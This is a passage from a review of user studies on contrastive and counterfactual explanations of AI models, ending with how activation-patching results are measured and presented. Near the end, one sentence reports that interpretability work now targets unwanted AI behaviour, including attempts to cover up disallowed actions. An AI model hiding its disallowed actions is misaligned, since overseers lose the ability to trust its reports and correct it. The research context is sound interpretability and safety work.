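To test whether contrast helps only when the foil is the right one, researchers have to vary the foil and keep everything else the same, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their exercise study. Other researchers have varied which counterfactual people see, or let people influence the choice.

### A foil based on other people's mistakes

Most methods for generating contrastive explanations take the foil from the model. They might use the class closest to the one the model chose, or a similar case with a different label. Buçinca and colleagues give the example of Zhang and Lim's framework for explaining how a model recognises emotions in voices. It compares two similar cases with different labels and describes the difference using high-level concepts people can interpret. A listener could probably make more sense of a difference in loudness than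 of differences in thousands of sound measurements. These concepts make the contrast easier to understand, but the emotion in the comparison case may not be the one the listener thought they heard.

Buçinca and colleagues instead used a second model to predict what people would get wrong. One task was to choose the best exercise for Natalie, who is 62 and retired, gets little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor and group activities. The researchers wrote a formula that scores each exercise on its intensity, up to three goals and two preferences. They fitted the formula's weights twice, once to an exercise scientist's rankings and once to lay people's choices. When the AI was right, its suggestion was the exercise with the highest expert score. The foil was the wrong answer lay people were most likely to give.

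For Natalie, the AI suggested pilates and the foil was resistance training. To find what separates the two, the program subtracts the foil's weighted points from the suggestion's, one dimension at a time. With made-up numbers, the subtraction looks like this:

| | Intensity | Muscle | Flexibility | Indoor | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance training | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
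| Difference | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Intensity and the two preferences cancel out, as missed payments did in the comparison of the two loans. GPT-4 then turned the remaining differences into a short text. People read that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates was better for flexibility. The ordinary explanation covered intensity, goals and preferences, and mentioned no other exercise.

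One group had no AI, and another got ordinary reasons. The other three groups saw the AI's suggestion contrasted with another exercise: the predicted foil, a random exercise, or one they had already chosen themselves. The display described both predicted and random foils as what "many people" would choose. This was often false for the random foils, but it meant the two displays differed only in the foil.

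### How much the right foil added

The first column of the table shows scores on the final five cases, which everyone did without AI, adjusted for their opening scores.

| What people saw | Correct without AI at the end | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Suggestion with ordinary reasons | 39% | 58% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Suggestion contrasted with their own first answer | 43% | 59% |
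| Suggestion contrasted with the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary reasons (p = .02, d = 0.35). The difference was eight percentage points, or a little under half a question out of five. The gain was modest, but it came after only 14 cases, and in four of those the explanation supported a wrong answer.

Random foils beat ordinary reasons by only two points, so comparing the suggestion with just any other exercise seems to add little. Most of the eight-point gain would then come from choosing a good foil. But the lead of predicted foils over random ones was only marginally significant (p = .09, corrected for multiple comparisons). The 95% interval for that effect, apparently uncorrected, runs from 0.02 to 0.50 standard deviations, so the benefit of a good foil could be negligible or larger than the whole measured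 advantage over ordinary reasons.

This was also a demanding test, because the random foils weren't very bad. About one in six would have matched the predicted foil by chance, and Buçinca and colleagues point out that most of the other exercises also suited the fictional person in some way. By contrast, a randomly chosen medical treatment would usually be absurd. The predicted foils could also have been better, because they came from a model of the average person and lay people's choices varied a great deal. A model fitted to each participant might have predicted their mistakes more accurately.

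The group whose own first answers served as foils scored 43%, which was not significantly different from the scores for predicted foils or ordinary reasons. This is harder to reconcile with the theory that the best foil is the one in the person's mind, since their own first answer should then be close to ideal. One possible reason is that people whose answer matched the AI's saw ordinary reasons instead of a contrast. That probably happened in about a third of cases, since unaided people pick the right exercise about 30% of the time. People who saw predicted foils got a contrast every time, so they could learn about a common mistake even when they had not just made it.

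People may also stop wondering about their first answer once they see the AI's, as the study of how listeners infer foils would suggest. They seem to have disliked having their choice criticised, since they felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw predicted foils. That is a good practical reason to predict the foil when possible, though how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned.

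The largest difference in the study, the 15-point lead of predicted foils over no AI, may be inflated. The researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI, but describe no such rule for the group without it. Adjusting for people's opening scores would correct only part of this imbalance. The rule matters less for comparisons among the four groups with AI, because it applied to all of them.

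After seeing predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did better than people who scored low (52% compared with 42%). Buçinca and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations may benefit some people more than others. The gap was not significant in the group that saw ordinary reasons, but showing that it was smaller there would require comparing the two gaps directly.

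### Two wrong answers side by side

None of the foils significantly reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people with AI chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Across all 14 cases, people who saw predicted foils were right about as often (56%) as those who saw ordinary reasons (58%), and both groups would have done better by copying every AI suggestion.

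The choice of foils can explain much of this. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the most popular wrong answer, and the foil was the next most popular one. People therefore compared two wrong answers, and the AI's was usually more appealing. A contrast with the right answer might have exposed the mistake, but a system that could identify the right answer would have suggested it. A more realistic foil would be the system's second choice, which would sometimes be correct.

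Asking people to decide before they see advice usually reduces over-reliance, but it did not here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument against a person's own answer is especially persuasive. If so, a well-chosen foil could make bad advice more dangerous, because the explanation would counter the objection that might have led the person to reject the advice.

The learning results also concern people's skill at the task, not their understanding of the AI. To teach people about a model, designers would probably need to base the foils on mistakes about the model rather than the task, for example by asking people to predict its outputs and using the most common wrong predictions.

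### The nearest counterfactual or a realistic one

Even when the alternative outcome is fixed, many inputs would lead to it, and a designer has to decide which to show. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced an online game for comparing ways of choosing. Players feed a group of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model uses the diet to predict how much the group will grow or shrink. After every second round, players see their last two diets and, for each, a similar diet that would have worked better.

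Nobody knows what aliens eat, so players can't rely on common sense as they could with the drink-driving app. An algorithm also generates the counterfactuals, so the experiment includes any unhelpful ones it produces. In the first test of the game, players who saw counterfactuals did better than players who saw no explanation.

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), Kuhl and colleagues used the game to compare two ways of choosing a counterfactual. One group saw the closest diet that would have given a better result. The other saw only diets that appeared in the model's training data, a common way to make counterfactuals plausible. Without this restriction, an algorithm may suggest a combination that never occurs in reality, or a change too slight for people to notice.

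The restriction has a drawback, as the loan example shows. The closest counterfactual for the refused applicant is an income just over €33,333, with the missed payment unchanged. If the lender shows only past customers, the nearest one who got the full loan might have earned €38,000 and missed no payments. The applicant then can't tell whether the income, the missed payment or both made the difference.

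In Kuhl and colleagues' study, the 40 players who saw the closest diets had significantly larger groups of aliens than the 34 who saw realistic ones, but only in the last two of 12 rounds. The overall difference between the two sets of players was not significant (p = .112). The researchers had expected realistic diets to help more. The game multiplied the number of aliens by a growth rate each round, so small differences in diet could build up into a large difference by the end. The late lead therefore doesn't show that players learned something only in the final rounds.

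Players who saw the closest diets were no better at explaining their success. When asked which of the five plants mattered, they got an average of 2.9 judgements right, compared with 3.2 for players who saw realistic diets and 2.5 for guessing. The two groups did not differ significantly, but only the group with realistic diets did significantly better than guessing. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players who saw the closest diets ended up with more aliens because small changes were easier to take in, or because they tried harder after feeling they had just missed a better result. A small change is also easy to adopt without understanding why it works, which would explain both the larger numbers of aliens and the weak answers about plants.

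Players' ignorance of alien diets is the game's main strength, but it also limits this result, because no diet could strike them as unrealistic. People know something about loans and criminal records, so a strange counterfactual may put them off, as it did one of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants. In such settings, a more realistic counterfactual may be better even if it is somewhat further from the original case.

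### Better and worse outcomes

A counterfactual can also describe how things could have gone worse. Psychologists call this a downward counterfactual, and they call one with a better outcome an upward counterfactual. They generally agree that thinking about better outcomes helps people prepare for next time. Thinking about worse ones may make people relieved and complacent, or may serve as a warning.

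In *For Better or Worse* (2023), Kuhl and colleagues compared the two in the same game with 158 players. One group saw only better diets, another saw only worse ones, and a third saw one of each every time. Players in a control group saw only their own past choices. Those who saw only better diets did better than the control group from the fourth round and better than the other two groups by the eighth. Those who saw one of each did better than the control group in the last five rounds. Those who saw only worse diets did no better than the control group.

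Kuhl and colleagues explain this by how well an explanation fits the person's goal. A player who wants more aliens presumably wonders why the group didn't grow faster. On this account, the upward counterfactuals had the right foil, faster growth, while showing the player a worse diet would not answer that question.

But the players could also have been copying. They could use a better diet in the next round whether or not they understood it. Copying would also explain why the players who saw one better and one worse diet came in between, since they received half as many diets worth copying. Players could simply avoid a worse diet, but to learn more from it they had to make an inference. For example, if removing two leaves of a plant would have slowed growth, adding some might speed it up. Players seem to have made little use of such inferences.

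Players' knowledge of the plants at the end of the game could help decide between these explanations. Out of ten judgements about whether a plant mattered, players who saw better diets got 6.6 right and players who saw worse ones got 5.2 (p = .028), where guessing would get about five. This suggests that upward counterfactuals taught players more than downward ones, but the control group scored 6.7. Kuhl and colleagues note that many people in that group answered "I do not know", which excluded them from this analysis and probably left the best-informed players. The study shows that upward counterfactuals helped people play the game better, but not that they taught people more about the model than playing did. A few final rounds in which players predicted the results of unfamiliar diets, without feedback, would have been a better test.

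The right direction probably depends on the person's purpose. Kuhl and colleagues describe an earlier study of loans and online advertising in which people chose between counterfactuals and a ranking of features by importance. After an unfavourable decision, they chose upward counterfactuals about as often as rankings. After a favourable one, they preferred rankings to downward counterfactuals. A customer who has received a loan has little reason to wonder how they might have been refused, but an auditor might want to know, because a downward counterfactual could show that a trivial change would have led to a refusal.

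### Letting people steer the search

Designers could avoid guessing which counterfactual people want by letting them choose. Studies of such interactive explanations have had mixed results, and many are hard to interpret because people with the interactive version could also get more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, a laboratory experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

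Their 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, spent 30 minutes investigating a model with two possible outputs. The inputs were five features labelled only A to E, of which three affected the output. Participants could look at ten cases and generate counterfactuals for each as often as they liked, ten at a time. The three groups differed in who controlled the search:

- In the *fixed* group, the algorithm treated all features alike.
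- In the *randomised* group, the computer changed the settings each time, making some features more likely to change and leaving others out.
- In the *user-controlled* group, participants adjusted these settings themselves with sliders.

Afterwards, participants identified the features that mattered, predicted the model's output for new cases and said what change would reverse it. The average scores out of ten were 7.7 for the fixed and randomised groups and 7.4 for the user-controlled group, with no significant differences. Going by the published standard deviations, the effect of user control compared with fixed settings was between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 0.6. Although the study was small, a large benefit from user control therefore seems unlikely.

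User control did change how people worked. Those who had it selected cases and generated counterfactuals about twice as often in total as the fixed group. They also left out a third of the features on average, perhaps to make the results easier to follow. They found the work more frustrating than the other two groups did, and their sense of understanding the algorithm was weaker than the fixed group's.

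Kölmel and colleagues describe the groups as having equal information, but they were equal only in what they could have looked at. The user-controlled group probably saw more counterfactuals, and more varied ones. That makes the lack of improvement more striking, but it may also mean that everyone had plenty of information. A participant who generated one set for each case would already have seen 100 counterfactuals. Choosing the right ones should matter more when people see only one or two, as a refused loan applicant would. The study also had no group without counterfactuals, so we don't know how much of the 7.7 was due to them.

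*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in a modified version of the alien game. Players had to find a healthy diet within a budget on each of three planets, and set a range for each plant to limit the search. If they failed, players in two of the three groups could press a help button to see a counterfactual. One group's counterfactuals came from UFCE, which looks for the nearest better diet within the player's ranges by changing one, two or three plants. The other group's came from DiCE, an established method that can produce several varied counterfactuals and also accepts limits from the user. The control group had no help button.

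Among the 70 people whose data the researchers analysed, the UFCE group scored highest in the game, followed by the DiCE group and then the control group. All three differences were significant. Both groups with counterfactuals were also better than the control group at identifying the plants that mattered, but did not differ significantly from each other. Identifying the plants is better evidence of learning than the game scores, because players could score well just by following the suggestions.

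The DiCE and UFCE groups gave the same kind of feedback, so this study compares two algorithms. It also compares getting counterfactuals with getting no help. It doesn't test whether counterfactuals work better with user feedback than without it, although Kölmel and colleagues cite it as showing that they do. The comparison between the algorithms is also less secure than one would expect from its p-value of .022, because Suffian had helped to develop UFCE, and the researchers excluded 10 of the 36 people who finished the experiment with DiCE but only 3 of the 23 who finished it with UFCE.

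To measure the value of feedback, researchers could give two groups of players counterfactuals from the same algorithm, using each player's own ranges in one group and another player's ranges in the other. Like the random foils in the exercise study, the borrowed ranges would test whether it matters that the choice is the person's own.

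## Do ratings and automatic scores show that an explanation works?

Experiments like the alien games take a long time to design and need many participants, so researchers often ask people to rate explanations instead, or calculate a score that needs no participants. A few recent studies have checked these substitutes against each other or against what people can do.

### Scores that need no participants

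Suppose the refused loan applicant could receive one of two counterfactuals. One changes only the income, to €35,000, and the other makes the same change and also removes the missed payment. The first changes fewer features and stays closer to the original case, so it gets better scores on the usual measures. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, calculated seven scores for 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease:

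| Score | What it measures | Designers usually want it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Low |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes | Low |
| Closeness | Distance from the changed case to similar cases in the training data | Low |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other | High |
| Oracle score | How confidently two different models put the changed case in the new class | High |
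| Trust score | How much nearer the changed case is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class | High |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features belongs to the ones that changed | High |

The researchers then compared the scores with ratings from 167 people, about 24 for each counterfactual. People said whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Their answers to the five questions were so similar that a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation, which suggests that people mostly reported a general impression.

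Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score was significantly related to the average rating, with a correlation of .31. The other six correlations were between −.1 and .1. The correlations differed by topic. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several ratings (−.38 to −.64). For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive ones (.37 to .52), and for heart disease none were significant. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about .5 or more.

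The direction of these correlations is unclear. People answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so low numbers are good ratings. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which would be right if they had reversed the scale first, but they don't mention doing so. The average understandability rating of 1.87 suggests that they reported it on the original scale, because on a reversed scale it would mean that people found most of the explanations hard to understand. If the correlations also use the original scale, people preferred more and larger changes, and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with high trust scores.

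An earlier study by some of the same researchers makes this second interpretation more plausible. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions about explanations of credit decisions. About 35% found the explanations detailed enough when they mentioned one feature, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. The main result of the later study holds under either interpretation, because a correlation near zero is weak whether it is positive or negative.

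Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven scores. On average, all the methods they report did worse than always guessing the average rating. They conclude that adding more scores doesn't help, but a method trained on about 20 counterfactuals will often fail even when the scores and ratings are related. All the counterfactuals also came from one algorithm that looks for small, realistic changes. A wider range of good and bad counterfactuals might have produced stronger correlations.

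The scores could still be useful, because the study didn't ask anyone to predict the model. In the first alien game that compared ways of choosing counterfactuals, players who saw the closest diets ended up with more aliens, a measure that doesn't depend on their opinion of the explanations. To find out whether a score matters, researchers have to vary it and measure what people can do.

### A score tested against predictions

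Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this for feature attributions. Their score was correctness, or how well an explanation matches what the model uses. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether one particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find without help. A highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch, depending on the group.

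After 20 practice trials with feedback, people predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines. They could still see the highlight, but it looked the same for both classes, so it didn't reveal the answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct highlights and dropped to 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the overlap fell.

An algorithm that raised correctness from 55% to 70% would score much better on automatic measures but would hardly help people. The step from 70% to 85% did help. The step from 85% to 100% might have, but the estimate ranges from a two-point loss to a 15-point gain. Even with perfect highlights, many people stayed close to chance. So correctness seems to be necessary for this kind of explanation to work, but a high score doesn't show that people have understood the explanation.

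### Which change would you accept?

Ratings and choices are better evidence when the question is about people's own preferences. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied which of two changes people would rather make to get a loan. One option had the smaller total change, and the other should have been easier according to weights the researchers chose by guessing how hard each feature was to change. In a pilot with 20 people, participants chose the option with the smaller total change about 64% of the time. But they disagreed about how hard the features were to change. One participant ranked credit score as the second easiest of five features, and another ranked it as the hardest.

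In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. The researchers used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. They then calculated a personal distance for each counterfactual:

personal distance = sum over features of (personal weight × size of change ÷ range of the feature)

Suppose one option raises income by 10% of its range and another reduces the loan by 20% of its range. The first is closer if both weights are 1. If someone finds income three times as hard to change, the weight on income is 3 and the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second is closer.

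In the second interview, people chose the option with the smaller personal distance over the one with the smaller ordinary distance 80.2% of the time. Many also had limits on the changes they would consider. One person rejected any change that needed a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. People chose rounded and exact figures about equally often.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and limits into a model of people's choices, and report that it was right 84% of the time. That figure comes from only 32 of the 369 choices, and from the same data they used to develop the model. The 80.2% figure is more convincing because the weights came from a separate interview. This figure is good evidence that a bank could use people's choices to find counterfactuals they would be willing to act on.

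But the counterfactual someone would most like to act on may not teach them the most about the model. A person who can't earn more will tend to choose counterfactuals that don't change income, and will learn little about how the model uses income. The participants never had to predict a decision, so the study can't show whether their preferred counterfactuals helped them understand the lender.

### Easy to read and easy to misread

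People can also understand an explanation correctly and then infer too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people and simple models that predicted the risk of a disease. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction would change with two of the features
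- a counterfactual, for example that the person would have been classed as low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation

For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. By design, the explanation settled only one of them. For the counterfactual, the unsettled statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors in the person's result. A counterfactual doesn't show which factors were most influential, though it is tempting to infer this from one. In the loan example, an income of €35,000 would have been enough for the full loan, yet the missed payment accounts for more of the difference between the applicant and the neighbour.

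The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The approximate figures are estimates from the published regression.

| Explanation | Statement people could settle | Statement people couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people usually did worse than chance at recognising what they couldn't infer. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. People did best on the statements they couldn't infer when they saw counterfactuals, but this may be because counterfactuals confused them more. Someone who often answers "cannot infer" will get more of those statements right and more of the statements that can be inferred wrong, which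 is the pattern for counterfactuals.

The statements also weren't equally hard. People could read the answer off the map, but for the counterfactual they had to judge whether a smaller change would have been enough. They could do this only if they assumed the counterfactual was the smallest change that would work, which its wording doesn't make clear. Some of the "wrong" inferences may also have been true of the model. The bar chart didn't show whether a higher BMI raised the predicted risk of diabetes, but people could reasonably guess that it did.

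High confidence didn't mean that people had avoided these mistakes. People who wrongly thought they could settle the second statement were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't. The difference was significant for feature importance and the model itself, but not for the map or the counterfactual. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "cannot infer" is a natural answer for someone who feels unsure.

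Participants also rated how easy each explanation was to understand. They rated the map easiest, followed by feature importance, the counterfactual and the model itself, the same order as in the first column of the table. So these ratings did show which explanations people could read, but not that people would read too much into the map and feature importance.

### What people can't rate

Ratings can even fail to distinguish an informative explanation from an empty one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security payments. One group read informative explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another read explanations that only restated the answer, such as that filing at 70 produced the most benefits in the long run. A third got the answers without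 explanations.

In a test without explanations, the choices of people who had read informative explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for people who had read empty ones (p = .0025) and 2.9 for people who had read none. But the two groups that had read explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI, partly because some of the questions were about whether they had enjoyed using it. On questions about whether the explanations had helped, the informative ones scored slightly higher, though not significantly (p = .091).

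Other studies in which people both rated explanations and predicted a system's output have had similar results. Warren and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal statements but did not predict more accurately with them. Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict which explanations would help. In the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, how well people felt they understood the system was unrelated to how well they predicted its output.

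This makes sense because people know whether a sentence confused them and whether they would change jobs to get a loan, but they can't tell from the explanation alone whether they understand the model correctly. Someone with a simple but wrong theory of how the lender decides may feel that everything is clear.

People's ratings can reflect their understanding better if they find out how accurate their predictions are. In the Social Security study, those who made smaller errors rated the practice session higher (a correlation of −.39 between error and rating), but they had seen their errors before they rated it. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were related to accuracy only in the group shown fully correct highlights. That was also the only group whose average accuracy rose clearly above chance during practice, so some people in it had probably noticed that they were doing well. Ratings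 may therefore give some information about understanding after people have tested themselves, but by then the researchers already have the test results.

### Language models as participants

A newer way to save money is to run the behavioural test on models instead of people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models that can process both text and images. They compared only how the explanations ranked for models and for people, because a model might be more accurate than people overall and still benefit most from the same explanation.

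One of the five was the drink-driving experiment. The models might have learned the formula for blood alcohol in training, so the researchers invented a new rule with five unnamed features. They gave each model five labelled examples, either alone, with a sentence naming a feature that partly caused the label, or with a counterfactual version of each example. Each model then predicted the labels of 300 new cases in each condition. Eight of the 14 models did best with counterfactuals, second best with causal sentences and worst with examples alone, the same order as the human averages. By chance, a model would match this order one time in six.

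The match between the model and human rankings is weaker evidence than it seems. The human ranking isn't well established, because counterfactuals' small lead over causal statements could easily be chance. The models in the counterfactual condition also saw ten labelled cases instead of five. Almost anything that learns from examples should do better with twice as many, so a model could match the human ranking without learning as people do. This imbalance is a problem even though the original experiment had it too.

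Across all five studies, the average correlation between the models' rankings and the human rankings was .65. Models were more likely to reproduce a human result when the difference between explanations was large. Very capable models can also be poor substitutes for human participants. When the task was to identify people's professions from short biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations could improve their answers only a little. Kenny and colleagues therefore left this task out of their main results.

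They recommend using models alongside user studies, for example to choose which explanations to test on people. That could save effort when one explanation is much worse than the rest. But most open questions about counterfactuals concern differences of a few percentage points, where the models' rankings are least reliable. Hong and Roth's results are another reason for caution, because explanations improved language models' predictions far more than people's.

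## What the results imply for presenting findings about a network's internals

Most of the explanations covered so far describe how a model's output depends on its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes that output by examining and changing its internal activations. The user studies give them some guidance on how to present their findings. These researchers also use contrasts to make their measurements, but the user studies did not test that use.

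### Copying one activation into another run

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a well-known example of activation patching. A language model should continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". To find the parts of the model that choose between the names, researchers can take these steps:

1. Run the model on this text, the *clean prompt*, and save its activations.
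2. Write an *altered prompt* that differs in one respect. If Mary gives the milk instead of John, the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the model on the altered prompt and record its output.
4. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the clean run.
5. Measure how far the output moves back towards "Mary", then repeat with other activations.

A common measure is the *logit difference*. A logit is the model's score for a word before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the target word's logit minus the foil's. Here the target is "Mary" and the foil is "John". Researchers often report the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

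recovery = (patched − altered) ÷ (clean − altered)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the altered prompt and 2 after the patch. The recovery is (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75. A patch with no effect would score 0, and one that fully restored the preference for "Mary" would score 1. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a similar scale and notes that scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1. For example, a patched difference of 5 would give a recovery of 1.125.

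Two activations on the same path could each have a recovery of 0.75, because an activation late in the network already contains the results of earlier steps. Readers can easily misinterpret the figure as meaning that one component produces three quarters of the result.

The recovery also depends on the measure. If "Mary" and "John" are the only likely words, the model gives "Mary" a probability of about 98% on the clean prompt, 2% on the altered one and 88% after the patch. The same patch therefore has a recovery of about 0.9 when measured by probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 XL, where the end of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

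### "Mary" rather than "John", or "Mary" rather than "the"?

The choice of foil can change the finding. Suppose that copying one component's activation adds 2 to the logit for "Mary", adds 2 to the logit for "John" and takes 1 from the logit for "the". The effect on "Mary" against "John" is 2 − 2 = 0, but the effect on "Mary" against "the" is 2 − (−1) = 3. One researcher could report that the component does nothing and another that it matters a lot, and both would be right about the question they asked. The component seems to help the model predict a name, but not choose which one.

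The altered prompt is a second choice. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with prompts about the Colosseum:

| Clean prompt | Altered prompt | What researchers can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Where the model handles the landmark |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Where it represents the language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Where it determines which fact to recall |

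The finding leaves out whatever the two prompts share, just as Miller's comparison of a bee with a fly left out their six legs. The altered run supplies what Miller calls a surrogate, because the model actually produced its output. The finding therefore answers a question with two contrasts: why does the model favour "Mary" over "John" in the original run, when it favoured "John" over "Mary" in the altered one?

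The foil and the altered prompt have to be chosen together. If the altered prompt only changes who gives the milk, a component that favours any name over "the" will probably behave the same way in both runs. Copying it will then have no effect with either foil. To find it, researchers would need an altered prompt where a name no longer fits, such as one ending "John left a bottle of milk in".

Even with a sensible foil, a logit difference can mislead. Suppose the altered run gives "Mary" a logit of 1 and "John" a logit of 5. A patch that damages the model might lower "John" to 1 and leave "Mary" at 1. The difference then rises from −4 to 0, which is a recovery of 0.5, although the logit for "Mary" has not increased. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to check the two words' logits separately.

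A recovery of 0 can also be misread. If the model needs two components to produce "Mary", restoring only one of them in the altered run may have no effect. Researchers would find both by patching in the other direction, because copying either component's altered activation into the clean run would break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe copying clean activations into the altered run as a test of what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse as a test of what is necessary to maintain it. Some networks also have backup components that partly take over when another fails. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked less important than it was.

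### Defining a measurement and explaining it

Whether researchers need a contrast to define a measurement is a separate question from whether readers benefit from seeing it.

Patching always involves a comparison, since even researchers who set an activation to zero compare the result with an ordinary run. A foil word is optional. Researchers could measure the probability of "Mary" alone or the change in the model's whole output, but then they could not separate components that favour "Mary" over "John" from components that favour both. For reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences, the data already contain a comparison. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, uses the answer people preferred and the one they rejected as the two runs. It measures the change in a single score, so nobody has to choose a foil word.

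These reasons concern what a number means, so a null result in a user study does not weaken them. Even if every reader ignored the word "John", the recovery of 0.75 would still measure "Mary" against "John".

A contrast that researchers need may be unhelpful to readers. Comparing "Mary" with "John" leaves out everything the model does to work out that a name comes next, which readers may need to know to predict its behaviour on other sentences.

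If an explanation leaves out the foil, readers may supply their own, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that this may not be the foil the explanation supports. Someone who reads that a component "matters for the answer 'Mary'" could reasonably think it determines which of the two names the network outputs, even if the researchers had used "the" as the foil.

### What people have been shown so far

Findings about internals used to be mostly for other researchers, but this is changing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term attempt to fully understand networks' mechanisms, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was a growing need for investigations of unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and for "legible public communication"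 about its causes. Lindsey adds that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which circumstances drove its decision. Google DeepMind's team had also turned to more practical problems (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

There is little evidence about how the public would interpret such findings. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people with no formal background in AI do activation patching themselves. In one example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user drags an activation from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto this run, and the answer changes to "Paris".

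In their experiment, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. The PatchLens group then averaged 7.44 correct answers out of 13, and the other group averaged 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. So PatchLens probably had no substantial advantage on this test, but we can't tell whether it was worse. The questions covered language models in general, such as whether they produce text one piece at a time, and none required predicting the result of a patch.

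PatchLens encouraged people to explore. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people who used the guide. More of its users also became more confident that they could explain "why a language model produced a particular response rather than a different one", though the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers asked people to rate how well they could answer this contrastive question, but did not ask them to answer it.

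Users of PatchLens could copy only one activation between one pair of prompts at a time. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a successful patch doesn't show that the information is stored only at the patched location, or that this location matters for other prompts. They also note that a patch with no effect is informative to a researcher, but a learner may think the tool is broken. One participant spent a long time on patching and still did not think it had worked.

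In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a display based on activations with 80 people designing a chatbot for emotional support. To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers averaged the model's activations after instructions to be empathetic and subtracted the average after instructions to be detached. They calculated how far the activations for a participant's own instructions pointed in the direction of this difference. One group saw the resulting scores as a chart before talking to their chatbot, and the other group didn't.

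The study illustrates the difference between the two questions. The researchers needed opposite instructions to define the score, but in the experiment they varied whether people saw the chart. People who saw it trusted the chatbot more but revised their instructions about as often as the control group. Participants generally misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but they made these predictions before anyone saw the chart, so the predictions can't show whether the chart improved people's understanding. The researchers also compared the predictions with the activation scores rather than the chatbot's behaviour, and the two may differ for some traits. When the researchers wrote instructions for different levels of each trait, the level explained only 34% of the variation in hallucination scores.

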